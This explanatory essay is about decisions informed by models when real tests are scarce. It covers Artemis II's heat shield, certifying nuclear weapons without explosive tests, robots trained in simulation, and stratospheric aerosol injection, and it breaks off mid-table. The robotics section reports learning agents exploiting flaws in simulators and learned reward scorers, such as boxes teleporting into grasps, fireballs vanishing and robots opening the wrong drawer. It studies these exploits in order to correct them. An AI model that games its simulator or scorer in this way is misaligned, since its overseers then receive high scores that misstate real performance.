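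Orion's manager, Howard Hu, still expected some char loss, but less than before. Charles Camarda, a heat-shield expert and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia disaster, was not convinced, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. Doubt was reasonable, because NASA had once drawn the wrong conclusion from ground tests and no capsule had flown the new path with this shield. Another flight without a crew would have resolved more of the uncertainty but would have caused further delay. However, engineers could now produce the cracking at will and knew which conditions prevented it, neither of which was true before Artemis I.

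Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and returned safely on 10 April. The safe return alone is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because even a heat shield with a one-in-ten chance of failing would usually work. The condition of the shield is better evidence. NASA (2026) reported far fewer and smaller areas of char loss than on Artemis I, consistent with the ground tests it had run after that flight. This was an independent check on the tests, since data from Artemis II had not been used to design them. The findings were preliminary, and NASA planned to cut samples from the shield and X-ray its interior that summer.

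## Nuclear weapons certified without explosive tests, 1992 to 2026

After Artemis I, NASA could examine a heat shield that had come back from the Moon. The designers of American nuclear weapons have been unable to gather equivalent evidence since 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing. They still have to judge whether each type of weapon would work on its first and only use, and they rely on computation, laboratory experiments and the records of more than a thousand earlier tests.

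### What replaced the tests

Until 1992 the weapons laboratories exploded experimental designs, finished weapons about to enter service and, occasionally, weapons taken from the stockpile. In *Field Testing*, a 1983 account of the Los Alamos test programme, Campbell, Diven and colleagues report that small changes in mass, shape or material had produced surprises that only full tests revealed. They thought no conceivable laboratory experiment could simulate how a modern weapon performs. They ran tests for a living and so had a reason to value them, but the surprises they described had happened.

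A programme called stockpile stewardship has replaced explosive testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, now runs it. Its scientists squeeze plutonium with explosives under the Nevada desert, in "subcritical" experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They also take weapons apart to look for decay. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, told senators in May 2026 that his staff run more than 1,000 tests on the stockpile each year, none of them nuclear explosions (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy*, 2026). At the same hearing, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, had released a record 8.6 megajoules by fusing hydrogen. That is about the energy of two kilograms of TNT. The laser lets physicists study fusion under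 extreme conditions, but even a one-kiloton bomb releases nearly 500,000 times as much energy.

These experiments are component tests, and only a computer model can combine their results into a forecast for a whole weapon.

### Margins and uncertainties

According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the laboratories began in 2001 to develop a common method for judging these forecasts, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). For each critical stage of the explosion, designers estimate how far the weapon is from failing and how wrong that estimate could be.

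Most American weapons explode in two stages. Ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium in the "primary", and the energy from the primary sets off a much larger "secondary". If the primary releases too little energy, the secondary fails. National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a review that Congress requested, defines the terms for this case:

M = (lowest expected primary yield) − (minimum yield the secondary needs)

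U = (how much lower the real yield might be) + (how much higher the real minimum might be)

In an invented example, a weapon's primary should yield at least 8 kilotons but might yield 0.5 less. Its secondary needs 5 kilotons from the primary, or perhaps 0.5 more. The margin M is therefore 8 − 5 = 3, the uncertainty U is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and M/U = 3. Even if both estimates are wrong by the full amount, the primary delivers 7.5 kilotons and the secondary needs 5.5. Any ratio above one passes this check, but the laboratories want it well above one because U is itself an estimate.

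The method works well for gradual changes that designers know about. For example, primaries contain a gas that boosts their yield, and part of it decays. If the ageing gas would eventually cut the invented weapon's yield to 6.5 kilotons, and M/U to 1.5, technicians could replace the gas bottle before that happened.

Suppose that a glue inside the weapon slowly gives off a vapour that corrodes a nearby part, and nobody knows about it. The corrosion reduces the primary's yield by 3.5 kilotons, to 4.5, and the secondary fails. The calculated ratio is still 3, because designers worked out M with a model that left out corrosion, and U includes only the uncertainties that somebody thought to list. The designers of Castle Bravo similarly left out lithium-7's contribution to the yield.

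A large margin gives some protection even against causes like this, but a high ratio may not. A second invented weapon with M = 0.6 and U = 0.2 also has a ratio of 3. An unnoticed loss of 1 kiloton would leave the first weapon with a margin of 2 kilotons but make the second one fail. Research that shrinks U therefore improves the ratio without protecting the weapon any better against unnoticed losses.

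The method's developers knew about this problem. In *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2006), Goodwin and Juzaitis call the "unknown unknowns" the most daunting issue and write that history suggests a major surprise in the stockpile every few years. They recommend outside reviewers and a "red team" free to do its own research on anything the designers have done.

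It also matters whether weapons would fail separately or together. The National Academies' committee compares two imaginary stockpiles. In one, manufacturing varies and 10% of the weapons are duds. In the other, all the weapons are alike, and there is a 10% chance that none of them works. Firing two weapons from the first stockpile raises the chance of at least one explosion to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%. Firing more weapons from the second leaves the chance at 90%. Ariane 5's backup computer didn't help for the same reason, since it shared the main computer's error.

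### The record since 1992

Each September the director of Los Alamos sends the government a letter assessing the laboratory's weapons (Mason, 2021, *The state of the nuclear stockpile*). The other laboratories make their own assessments. According to former energy secretary Moniz, in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump's Remarks*, the laboratory directors, the military commander of the nuclear forces and the secretaries of energy and defense have certified every year since 1996 that they have no technical or military need for an explosive test.

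These certifications are expert judgements, so thirty of them are much weaker evidence than thirty successful explosions would be. They are still some evidence, because the directors could have asked for a test in any year and did not. It is unclear whether the directors would benefit more from asking for a test or from certifying without one, since their laboratories receive the money for the substitutes for testing but would also run the tests.

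Studies of ageing have produced more specific results. Plutonium damages itself as it decays, and in the 1990s nobody knew how long the weapons' plutonium cores would last. Scientists added a faster-decaying form of plutonium to samples to speed up the damage, and in 2006 the laboratories concluded that most cores would last at least 85 years. Like the ground tests of Orion's heat shield, an accelerated test can mislead if the faster process does different damage. But the laboratories could also compare their samples with plutonium that had aged naturally for decades.

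Better instruments and computers have also helped scientists explain old explosions. *Trinity revisited* (Bishop and Spivey, 2021) describes how 120 people reanalysed the first nuclear explosion, wrote 46 papers and revised its estimated yield upward. Better measurements of old tests give modellers more accurate data to match, but they cannot show how well a model predicts the behaviour of a weapon that nobody has exploded. Goodwin and Juzaitis wanted to go further and explain the tests that had surprised their designers, so that each surprise would become a known way for a weapon to fail.

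### Codes fitted to old tests

During the testing years, Goodwin and Juzaitis write, designers often used "ad-hoc multipliers" in their computer programs, or codes, to make the results match the tests. Such codes worked best for weapons that fell between ones already tested. The codes still had four adjustable numbers, which scientists call knobs, when the National Academies' committee examined them in the late 2000s. The knobs stood in for processes that nobody understood in detail, which the committee called the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

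A knob set to match old tests can give wrong predictions for a new design. Suppose a code omits an energy loss that reduces the yield of tested weapons by 10%. Designers notice that the code's predictions are too high and set a knob to multiply them by 0.9. The code now matches every old test. But in a new design, the same loss reduces the yield by 30%. If the design would yield 10 kilotons without the loss, the code predicts 9 and the weapon yields 7.

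The committee concluded that only comparison with experiments can measure a model's error, and that nobody had a clear way to estimate the error for an experiment not yet done. It also found that the laboratories had concentrated on varying the codes' inputs. As with Curiosity's simulated landings, this cannot reveal a mistake that every run shares.

None of this is a strong objection to certifying the old weapons, which are tested designs that have aged a few decades, but the objection gets stronger as weapons change from those designs.

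### New warheads without a test

The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* considers how far QMU could support a new design. Its example is the WR-1, a missile warhead that the Livermore laboratory designed for the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme, which the government abandoned in 2009. Cold War designers sought the most yield for the least weight, so their missile warheads had fairly thin margins. Livermore was allowed a heavier weapon for the same yield, so it started from tested designs and strengthened the primary. An untested weapon designed this way could plausibly be more dependable than a tested one.

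But increasing one margin can reduce another. Adding plutonium raises the yield of the primary, but it also makes a nuclear explosion more likely if an accident sets off the surrounding explosives at a single point. The committee thought the WR-1's programme of experiments was minimal and left too little room for an unexpected result.

The committee answered that a new weapon could in principle do without a test if it was "close" to weapons in the archive, preferably between two of them, and had ratios above about 3. It admitted that the laboratories had no agreed way to measure closeness. It also cited the bombs of 1945 as evidence that new designs can work, and said their designers had predicted the yields to within a factor of two. That is hard to reconcile with Trinity, whose yield exceeded its planners' best estimate by much more than a factor of two.

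The warheads now in development mostly follow the committee's advice. The W87-1, for a new land-based missile, updates an existing warhead and uses newly made plutonium cores. NNSA has said that the W93, for submarines, will draw on tested designs and need no explosive test. Williams told the senators that the W80-5, for a cruise missile, evolved directly from the W80-4. But the W80-4, itself a modernised version of an older warhead, has never been exploded. Even if each weapon is close to the one before it, the latest may differ noticeably from any tested design.

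Experts disagree about how much such changes matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on the Future of the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2015) reports no agreement among participants on the risk of combining parts that had never been tested together in a nuclear explosion.

Pressure is growing to design weapons that differ more from those in the test archive. Williams (2026) told a House committee that NNSA wants a "more diverse, flexible, and effective deterrent", and Wright expects AI to help design weapons that are more robust and easier to make. A program that searches thousands of designs for the one with the best calculated performance could find a real improvement, or a design that looks good only because the code is wrong about it. If the design were far from any in the archive, there would be no old test to check the calculation against.

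### The dispute over resuming tests

Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world, "not just by using computer models". Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* quotes both him and an official nominated as the NNSA's deputy head, who disagreed because the country already had so much data.

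In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that testing the weapons is the job of the Department of Energy, which already tests them in many ways without nuclear explosions. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions, and others took it to mean missile tests. Statements from the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the matter.

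Officials have since mostly agreed that the stockpile does not technically need explosive tests. Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command the nuclear forces, supported the latest certification and saw no need for warhead tests, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May 2026 Wright told Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada that the heads of the laboratories had again certified the stockpile and that explosive testing was not needed to assure its reliability. But he would not rule out a test, because the president might have "other reasons". Williams agreed that testing was not technically necessary and said it was up to the president to weigh the political and geopolitical sides of the decision. Rosen has helped introduce a bill to stop any president from resuming tests alone, according to the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's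 *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed* (2026).

A few explosions would reveal little about the rate of random failures. To be 95% confident that at least nine weapons in ten work, the laboratories would need 29 successes without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. They could learn much more from a single explosion about a flaw that every weapon of a type shares, such as a mistake in the code. The technical case for testing is therefore weakest for the old weapons, whose designs passed such tests long ago, and would be strongest for a design very different from those already tested. The officials' assurances concern the present stockpile, so they do not show that a much more novel weapon could be certified without a test.

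Other countries would probably respond to an American test with their own. Experts quoted in a Defense News report (Losey, 2025) thought this would give rivals a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. China has carried out only about 45 tests, so it has more to learn from new ones than the United States does.

Some other reasons for testing are unrelated to whether the weapons work. Bolt (2026), in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*, reports that Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, wants tests to find out how modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack, including the electromagnetic pulse. This is a fair question because computers and power grids have changed a great deal since 1992, but Campbell and colleagues note that underground tests can reproduce only some of a weapon's effects. To expose a real power grid to the pulse, the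 government would have to explode a weapon high above the ground, which a treaty has banned since 1963.

The United States has also accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020 and muffling it to hide it from seismic monitors. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off ordinary explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Williams had told senators in May that the explosives would go inside a cavern dug for the purpose, to imitate a muffled explosion. The week after the experiment, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the two governments were talking about visiting each other's nuclear sites. By early December the United States had still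 not exploded a nuclear weapon, and Trump had not withdrawn the order.

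## Robots trained in simulation and the sim-to-real gap, 1995 to 2026

Roboticists can compare a simulated robot with a real one every day, whereas weapons designers have had no nuclear explosion to check a new prediction against since 1992. Roboticists can therefore measure the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between simulated and real conditions and the performance a robot's controller loses because of it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a mathematical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, traces the problem to work that Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey published in 1995 on robots whose controllers had evolved in simulation.

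### Trial and error inside a model

In reinforcement learning, a program improves a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller receives the robot's sensor readings and chooses an action, such as how hard to drive each motor. The designers write a rule that scores the result with a number called the reward. For a walking robot, the reward might increase with each metre it covers and decrease if it falls over. The program then adjusts the controller to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and repeats the process, often millions of times.

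A real robot would wear out or injure someone long before it had made enough attempts to learn by trial and error. A modern simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once, faster than real time, and a simulated fall breaks nothing. Training in simulation therefore makes trial and error possible, but the controller learns from mistakes it makes in a model of the world.

### Three gaps

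Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, survey the field and separate differences between the simulator and the world from the harm those differences do. In their formulas, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is an action. T gives the probabilities of each possible next state, O gives the probabilities of each possible sensor reading, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

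Dynamics gap = average of D(T_sim(next state, given s and a), T_real(next state, given s and a))

Perception gap = average of D(O_sim(reading, given s), O_real(reading, given s))

Performance gap = |J_sim − J_real|

J is the expected total reward for a given controller, usually with later rewards weighted less. The first two averages are over states and actions that occur in the real world.

A robot can work well even if the first two gaps are large. If it constantly checks its position and corrects its course, errors in the simulator's friction may hardly matter. Aljalbout and colleagues report that a model that is accurate around good behaviour produces better controllers than one that is equally accurate everywhere.

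The definitions have two weaknesses. A controller that fails completely both in the simulator and on the robot has a performance gap of zero, so a small gap is useful only if the performance is good. And because the dynamics gap is an average over real situations, a simulator can score well while being badly wrong about situations that real robots seldom enter but a controller in training may enter often.

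### Where simulators go wrong

Simulators leave things out to save computing time, or because nobody can measure them well. The survey lists dozens of such errors, with the symptoms each one causes. Five common ones are:

| Source of error | Usual simplification | Symptom on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Hard objects touch at single points | A grasp slips or becomes unstable |
| Friction | One fixed value, often a poor estimate | The robot overshoots or stops short |
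| Motors | Force appears instantly and in proportion to the command | Fast movements come out jerky or late |
| Batteries | The voltage never drops | The joints push less hard than the controller intended |
| Delays | Every message arrives at once | The robot freezes, slows down or makes jerky emergency movements |

Simulated cameras have similar faults, such as missing lens distortion, and simulated people usually follow simple preset patterns.

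### How small errors add up

Suppose that at every step the simulator's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest disagreement about the probability of any event. Suppose also that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that the task lasts H steps. The simulated and real robots can then be imagined running side by side, with at most a chance ε of parting company at each step. After t steps, the chance that they have parted is at most tε. Once they have parted, each step can change the total by at most 1. Adding up the steps gives:

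Difference in total reward ≤ ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2 ≈ εH²/2

Over 100 steps, a robot can score at most 100 points. An ε of 0.001 can lower its score by about 5 points, and an ε of 0.01 can lower it by about 50.

This sum slightly overcounts, because two robots that have already parted cannot part again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct for this. If the simulator has the rewards right, their limit is:

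H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε

For the same two cases, this limit is 4.8 points and 37 points. No general limit can be lower, since Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches it. Their example is much like a robot that can fall but cannot get up. It has a good state that earns 1 point per step and a permanent bad state that earns nothing. In one version the good state is also permanent, and in the other there is a chance ε at each step of dropping into the bad state.

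Most robots do better than the limit because they can recover from small mistakes. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a different limit for systems in which small deviations do not grow too quickly. That condition suits a wheeled robot on a flat floor better than a robot hand about to lose its grip. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the practical objection that total variation is hard to measure, so engineers usually train a model to keep its predicted next state close to the real one, which is a different goal. The paper suggests that poor single predictions cause many of the failures that people blame on accumulated error.

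Some researchers limit the accumulation of error by keeping simulated runs short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the growth with H² as their reason for simulating fewer than about ten steps at a time. With an ε of 0.01, the loss over ten steps can be less than half a point out of 10. But each short run has to start from real data, and someone planning an action that has never happened has to simulate it from beginning to end.

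### Why optimising makes it worse

A simulator might score 999 out of 1,000 controllers correctly, none of them above 80 points, but give 100 points to one that is useless. An engineer who tests one controller at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering the mistake, while a program that searches for the highest score will choose the useless controller every time. Improving the search makes it more likely to find controllers that the simulator overrates.

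A model may overrate the controller that does best in it and underrate the one that would do best in reality. Lobel and Parr find that choosing the first over the second can therefore lose up to twice the model's maximum error in scoring a single controller. With an ε of 0.01 over 100 steps, the loss could reach 73 points out of 100.

Researchers have collected many examples of evolved creatures that benefited from errors in their simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a simulator that saved computing time by advancing in coarse steps. Between steps, the lowest parts of some creatures sank into the ground without the program detecting a collision. The program then corrected their position by pushing them upwards, and evolution favoured bodies that got this push.

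In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network on recordings of a computer game in which the player dodges fireballs, until the network could predict what would follow each action. Such a network is called a world model. They then trained a player entirely inside the network's imitation of the game. The player found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever shooting. In one version of the imitation, players usually got a perfect score of 2,100, but in the actual game they did worse than a player that moved at random. *World Models* (2018), a longer account, adds that the player sometimes made fireballs vanish after the monsters had fired them. The player also had access to the network's internal state, which probably made the flaws easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber tried making the imitation more random so that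 a trick that worked once would not work reliably.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such flaws are almost unavoidable. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of controllers in the reverse of their real order. When designers can vary a controller continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all controllers in their real order or rates them all the same. This holds even if designers consider only controllers that are nearly the best.

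The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states and actions, and it does not say how serious the wrong rankings are. Many may involve differences too small to matter. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead a designer can safely plan. If the designer will tolerate a reversal of up to g points, a simple sufficient rule is:

Steps ahead < √(g/ε)

With a model error ε of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1 points, the planning horizon is √100, or 10 steps. A tolerance of 1 point allows about 32 steps. Planning ten times as far ahead with the same tolerance requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

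### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to measure the real robot. Engineers send it a series of commands, record how it moves and replay the commands in the simulator. They then adjust the simulated masses, friction and delays until the two motions match as closely as possible. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that several combinations of settings may fit equally well. A block may be hard to push because it is heavy or because the table is rough. Choosing the wrong explanation does no harm while the robot only pushes the block across that table, but it matters when the robot tries to lift it. If the simulator treats a flexible part as rigid, no combination of settings will make it accurate. Designers who adjusted settings in their weapons codes to match old tests ran the same risk.

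A second method, domain randomisation, allows for uncertainty in the simulator's numbers by varying them. Before each practice run, the program draws new values for friction, mass, delays, lighting and other properties from ranges the engineers have chosen. The controller gets a high average score only if it copes with most combinations, and the engineers hope that real conditions are among them. Curiosity's engineers randomised their simulated landings to check a spacecraft, whereas roboticists do it to train the controller. If the ranges are wide, a robot trained to cope with ice may walk too cautiously on carpet. The method in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses recordings from the real system to concentrate the random draws on plausible values.

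Engineers can also train a neural network to correct the simulator's errors. They run the same commands in simulation and on the robot, and train the network to predict the difference between the results. They then add its prediction to the simulator's output and retrain the controller. The survey mentions corrections of this kind for the air forces on fast drones and for a soft, air-powered arm. This method can correct for effects missing from the simulator's equations, which measurement alone cannot do. But the network learns only from the recorded motions, and the new controller may move the robot in ways the recordings don't cover, so engineers often have to collect more data and repeat the process.

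The last remedy is to let the controller adapt while it works. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), Iannotta, Yang and colleagues added a second network that estimates properties such as mass and friction from the robot's recent movements and passes the estimate to the controller. One way to train this network is to compare its estimates with the true values, which a simulator can supply. They tested this on a standard control problem and on a real robot arm that pushed a box to a target. Controllers with an estimate beat ordinary domain randomisation in every setting, although the best way to train the estimator varied with the task. The robot has to move before it can estimate anything, so this is trial and error within a single attempt, and it works if the first movements do no lasting harm.

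### What randomisation guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out when training in a randomised simulator is enough without real data. They measured the gap as the reward the best possible controller would earn in the real world minus the reward the trained controller earns there. Unlike the performance gap, this measure cannot be zero for a robot that fails both in simulation and in the real world.

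Their main result requires three conditions. One of the M simulated versions must match reality. The controller must have a memory, so that it can use what has happened so far. And a robot in any state must be able to reach any other state within D steps on average. If training then finds the controller with the best average score, the gap is at most a constant times:

D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

This grows more slowly than H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer, roughly halving when the task is four times as long. This happens because the robot can use its early steps to work out which version of the world it is in, and behave well from then on. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any controller has a loss that grows with √H, so better training cannot remove the gap entirely. When the engineers draw from continuous ranges, they have no chance of drawing an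 exact match to reality, so the result requires a reasonable chance of drawing a close version, and close versions must give similar results.

The third condition excludes unrepeatable decisions, such as driving off a cliff, because the robot cannot return to the top in any number of steps. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to H, which is the fastest it can grow. Suppose half of the simulated worlds have an invisible, inescapable pit on the left and the other half have one on the right. A robot could practise in both kinds of world a million times and still have only an even chance of choosing the safe side in the real world, because it cannot find out where the pit is without risking a fall.

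The first condition also fails if every simulated version treats a soft handle as rigid, because no variation in weight will make any of them match the real handle. The Castle Bravo calculation failed in the same way. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful, since √(M³) is about 32 with ten versions and 1,000 with a hundred.

### From robot hands to learned simulators

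Training in simulation has worked better in practice than the theory might suggest. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 2019, four-legged robots that crossed rough ground in 2020, and drones that beat human champions in races in 2023. All three used domain randomisation, and the engineers working on the walking robots and racing drones also measured their real machines to improve the simulators.

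Training robots in simulation to handle objects has been harder than training them to walk. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* that a simulator for walking mostly has to model the robot's own body accurately, while a simulator for handling objects also has to predict how the robot affects its surroundings. It is hard to write equations for how a bag of gravel shifts or how a T-shirt moves as a robot folds it.

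Two recent approaches try to get around the sim-to-real gap. One is to train on large numbers of synthetic examples. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used a planning program to generate about 800 simulated demonstrations for each of four tasks, with random textures, lighting, camera angles and object positions. They trained a model to predict both the robot's next actions and what its cameras would see, then ran it on a real arm with no real demonstrations. In ten attempts at each task, it lifted a banana five times, lifted a brick five times, opened a drawer twice and put a strawberry in a bowl twice, for an average success rate of 35%. A different kind of controller, trained on 50 real demonstrations per task, averaged 25%.

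The comparison is weak evidence that synthetic data is better. Chance could easily produce a difference of 14 successes to 10 in 40 attempts each, and Wang and colleagues say that it is not a controlled test of the two designs. Their model also began as a video generator trained on other footage, so the simulator was not its only source of information about how objects move. The result does show that a controller can sometimes handle real objects when all the demonstrations it trained on were simulated.

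The other approach is to learn the simulator from video of a real robot, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with the game. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces the line from that work to large systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos. A learned simulator can include a soft handle without anyone writing its physics, because the handle is in the recordings. It is less dependable about anything the recordings don't show. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that the most important events, including rare failures that threaten safety, may never appear in the training data.

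Amigo's team built learned simulators for three robots. An arm had to push a T-shaped block into position, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a small football goal, and a humanoid had to pick up a box by its flexible handle. In the first version of the humanoid's simulator, the controller learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, and the box then teleported into its grasp. In another run, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box towards itself with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

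Amigo and colleagues used these exploits to find the simulator's weak points. They ran the controller that relied on them on the real humanoid, where the box stayed on the table, and added the recordings to the training data. They did this seven times. People wearing headsets also explored the simulator by hand, looking for odd behavior. The final controllers succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the block, nine with the cube and eight with the box.

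The accuracy of the simulators seems to explain most of the success. Controllers trained in a smaller, cruder learned model never succeeded on any of the three robots. The training method mattered too, since a standard reinforcement-learning method using the same accurate simulators succeeded in one, four and one attempts out of ten. But a controller that only imitated human demonstrations lifted the box seven times out of ten, so practice in the simulator had at most a small advantage for that task.

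### Simulators as judges

Developers also use simulators to decide which controller to install. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend testing several controllers both in simulation and on the real robot, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means that an improvement in simulation usually carries over to the real robot. This validates the simulator only for controllers like the ones tested. A new controller that relies on a flaw in the simulator could still perform poorly on the real robot despite a high simulated score.

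Simulated results may also correlate well with real ones while misrepresenting how failures happen. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether world models reproduce the errors controllers make, the stage at which they fail, and the changes in a scene that turn success into failure. Tests of seven world models on simulated tasks and a real humanoid found substantial gaps. Such gaps matter more for a single attempt than for a factory robot, because someone who knows only that a plan works nine times in ten does not know which condition to check before starting.

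Even when a simulation's physics is right, its scoring can be wrong. Designers increasingly use a neural network to score the robot from camera images. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained with such scores succeeded more often, but they also acted on the wrong object more often, for example by opening the wrong drawer. In a hypothetical case, a robot might open the right drawer in 20 of 100 attempts before training, the wrong one in 10 and none in 70. After training, the figures might be 60, 35 and 5. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would miss the increase in wrong actions, which in some settings do far more harm than no action. The researchers also saw the effect on a physical robot, and removed it by changing how they calculated the reward.

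### How many real trials came first?

Roboticists describe a controller as working "zero-shot" if it succeeds on the real robot without any further training there. This can sound like getting an action right the first time, but for the learned simulators it describes only the last stage of the work:

| Task | Real experience used in training | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Push a block into position (Amigo and colleagues) | 4 hours of recordings | 9 of 10 |
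| Push a cube into a goal (Amigo and colleagues) | 12 hours | 9 of 10 |
| Lift a box by its handle (Amigo and colleagues) | 20.9 hours, including 4.4 hours from seven rounds with controllers that exploited the simulator | 8 of 10 |
| Four tasks with an arm (Wang and colleagues) | No robot demonstrations, but a video model trained beforehand | 14 of 40 |

Even these hours exclude the experience that went into the lower-level controllers, which other engineers had developed earlier. The four-legged robot and the humanoid both relied on those controllers to keep their balance and carry out movements. With only ten attempts, the success rates are also uncertain. Nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

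The three learned simulators were built from recordings that did not have to show the robots succeeding. Much of the material was unstructured play, in which the robot moved about and pushed things without a goal. For some unrepeatable actions, people could collect similar recordings by practising with the same equipment on harmless targets. The seven rounds with the humanoid are harder to replace. In each round, the researchers took a controller that looked excellent in simulation, tested it on the real robot doing the real task, and used its failures to correct the simulator. Wang's team had no such rounds, and its controller failed in 26 of its 40 attempts.

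## Deliberate cooling of the climate: a decision only models can inform, 1991 to 2026

Climate scientists have no second Earth on which to test deliberate cooling, as roboticists have a real robot on which to test what their simulator predicts. The cooling method they have studied most is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up. The gas would form tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect some sunlight back to space. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as anyone wanted the cooling.

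The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review by Britain's national academy of science, reports that cooling the planet by 1°C would take injections of 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. It puts the typical cost at a few tens of billions of dollars a year. The injections might have to continue for decades or even centuries. They would mask warming without removing carbon dioxide, which would keep acidifying the oceans.

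### Why a small trial shows so little

The world's average temperature varies by roughly a tenth of a degree from year to year for natural reasons, and this can hide a small deliberate cooling. Suppose that researchers compare the average over the n years before injection starts with the average over the n years after. If single years typically vary by σ, the uncertainty in the difference is σ√(2/n). A cooling of δ stands out only if it is about twice as large as that, which requires:

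n ≥ 8σ²/δ²

With σ at 0.1°C, a cooling of 0.1°C takes 8 years to detect, and a cooling of 0.05°C takes 32. These estimates are optimistic, because consecutive years tend to have similar temperatures and greenhouse gases keep warming the planet in the meantime. Temperatures vary more in a single place. In a city where σ is 0.7°C, a cooling of 0.5°C would take about 16 years to detect.

The Royal Society reproduces four simulations of Beijing from one climate model that differ only in their natural variation. All four have the same greenhouse gases and the same plan for injection from 2035. In the first decade of injection, the city's temperature rebounds upwards in one, keeps rising in another, levels off in the third and falls in the fourth. A real government would see only one such decade and could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

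Droplet growth is another obstacle to testing. Much of the sulphur added to air that already contains droplets makes them larger, and larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner. The first tonne therefore cools more than the last, and nobody can measure this by releasing a little gas into clean air. In 2010 some climate scientists concluded that a real test would need full-scale injection for about a decade, which would amount to deployment. They warned that injecting 5 million tonnes a year might also weaken the summer rains in Africa and Asia, on which more than two billion people depend for food and water.

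MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that injection below full scale could provide meaningful tests of the climate's response within a decade. They used a climate model to work out how a weaker test could compensate by lasting longer. The two positions are closer than they sound, because researchers could probably measure the global cooling from a reduced programme, but changes in regional rainfall are much harder to detect, and the droplets would still spread over much of the planet.

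Even at full scale, observers would need years to tell one injection strategy from another. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) trained a program to recognise five strategies that inject at different latitudes but aim for the same global temperature. The program used a year's temperatures, rainfall and sea ice, and was tested on simulations it had not seen. It could reliably tell the strategies apart only 8 to 14 years after injection began, and in its best year it was right 87% of the time, against 20% for guessing. All the simulations came from one climate model. A program trained on a model would face a sim-to-real gap when applied to the real Earth, and would probably take longer.

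### What small experiments could settle

Small outdoor experiments can still test particular steps between the aircraft and the cooling. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, a research plan that a non-profit organisation published in September 2026, puts these tests in order:

| Stage | What researchers would check | Time | Cost | Estimated cut in uncertainty about the cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
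| Existing evidence | What laboratories, models and past eruptions can already show | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | None given |
| Small outdoor experiments | Whether droplets form and grow as models predict | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
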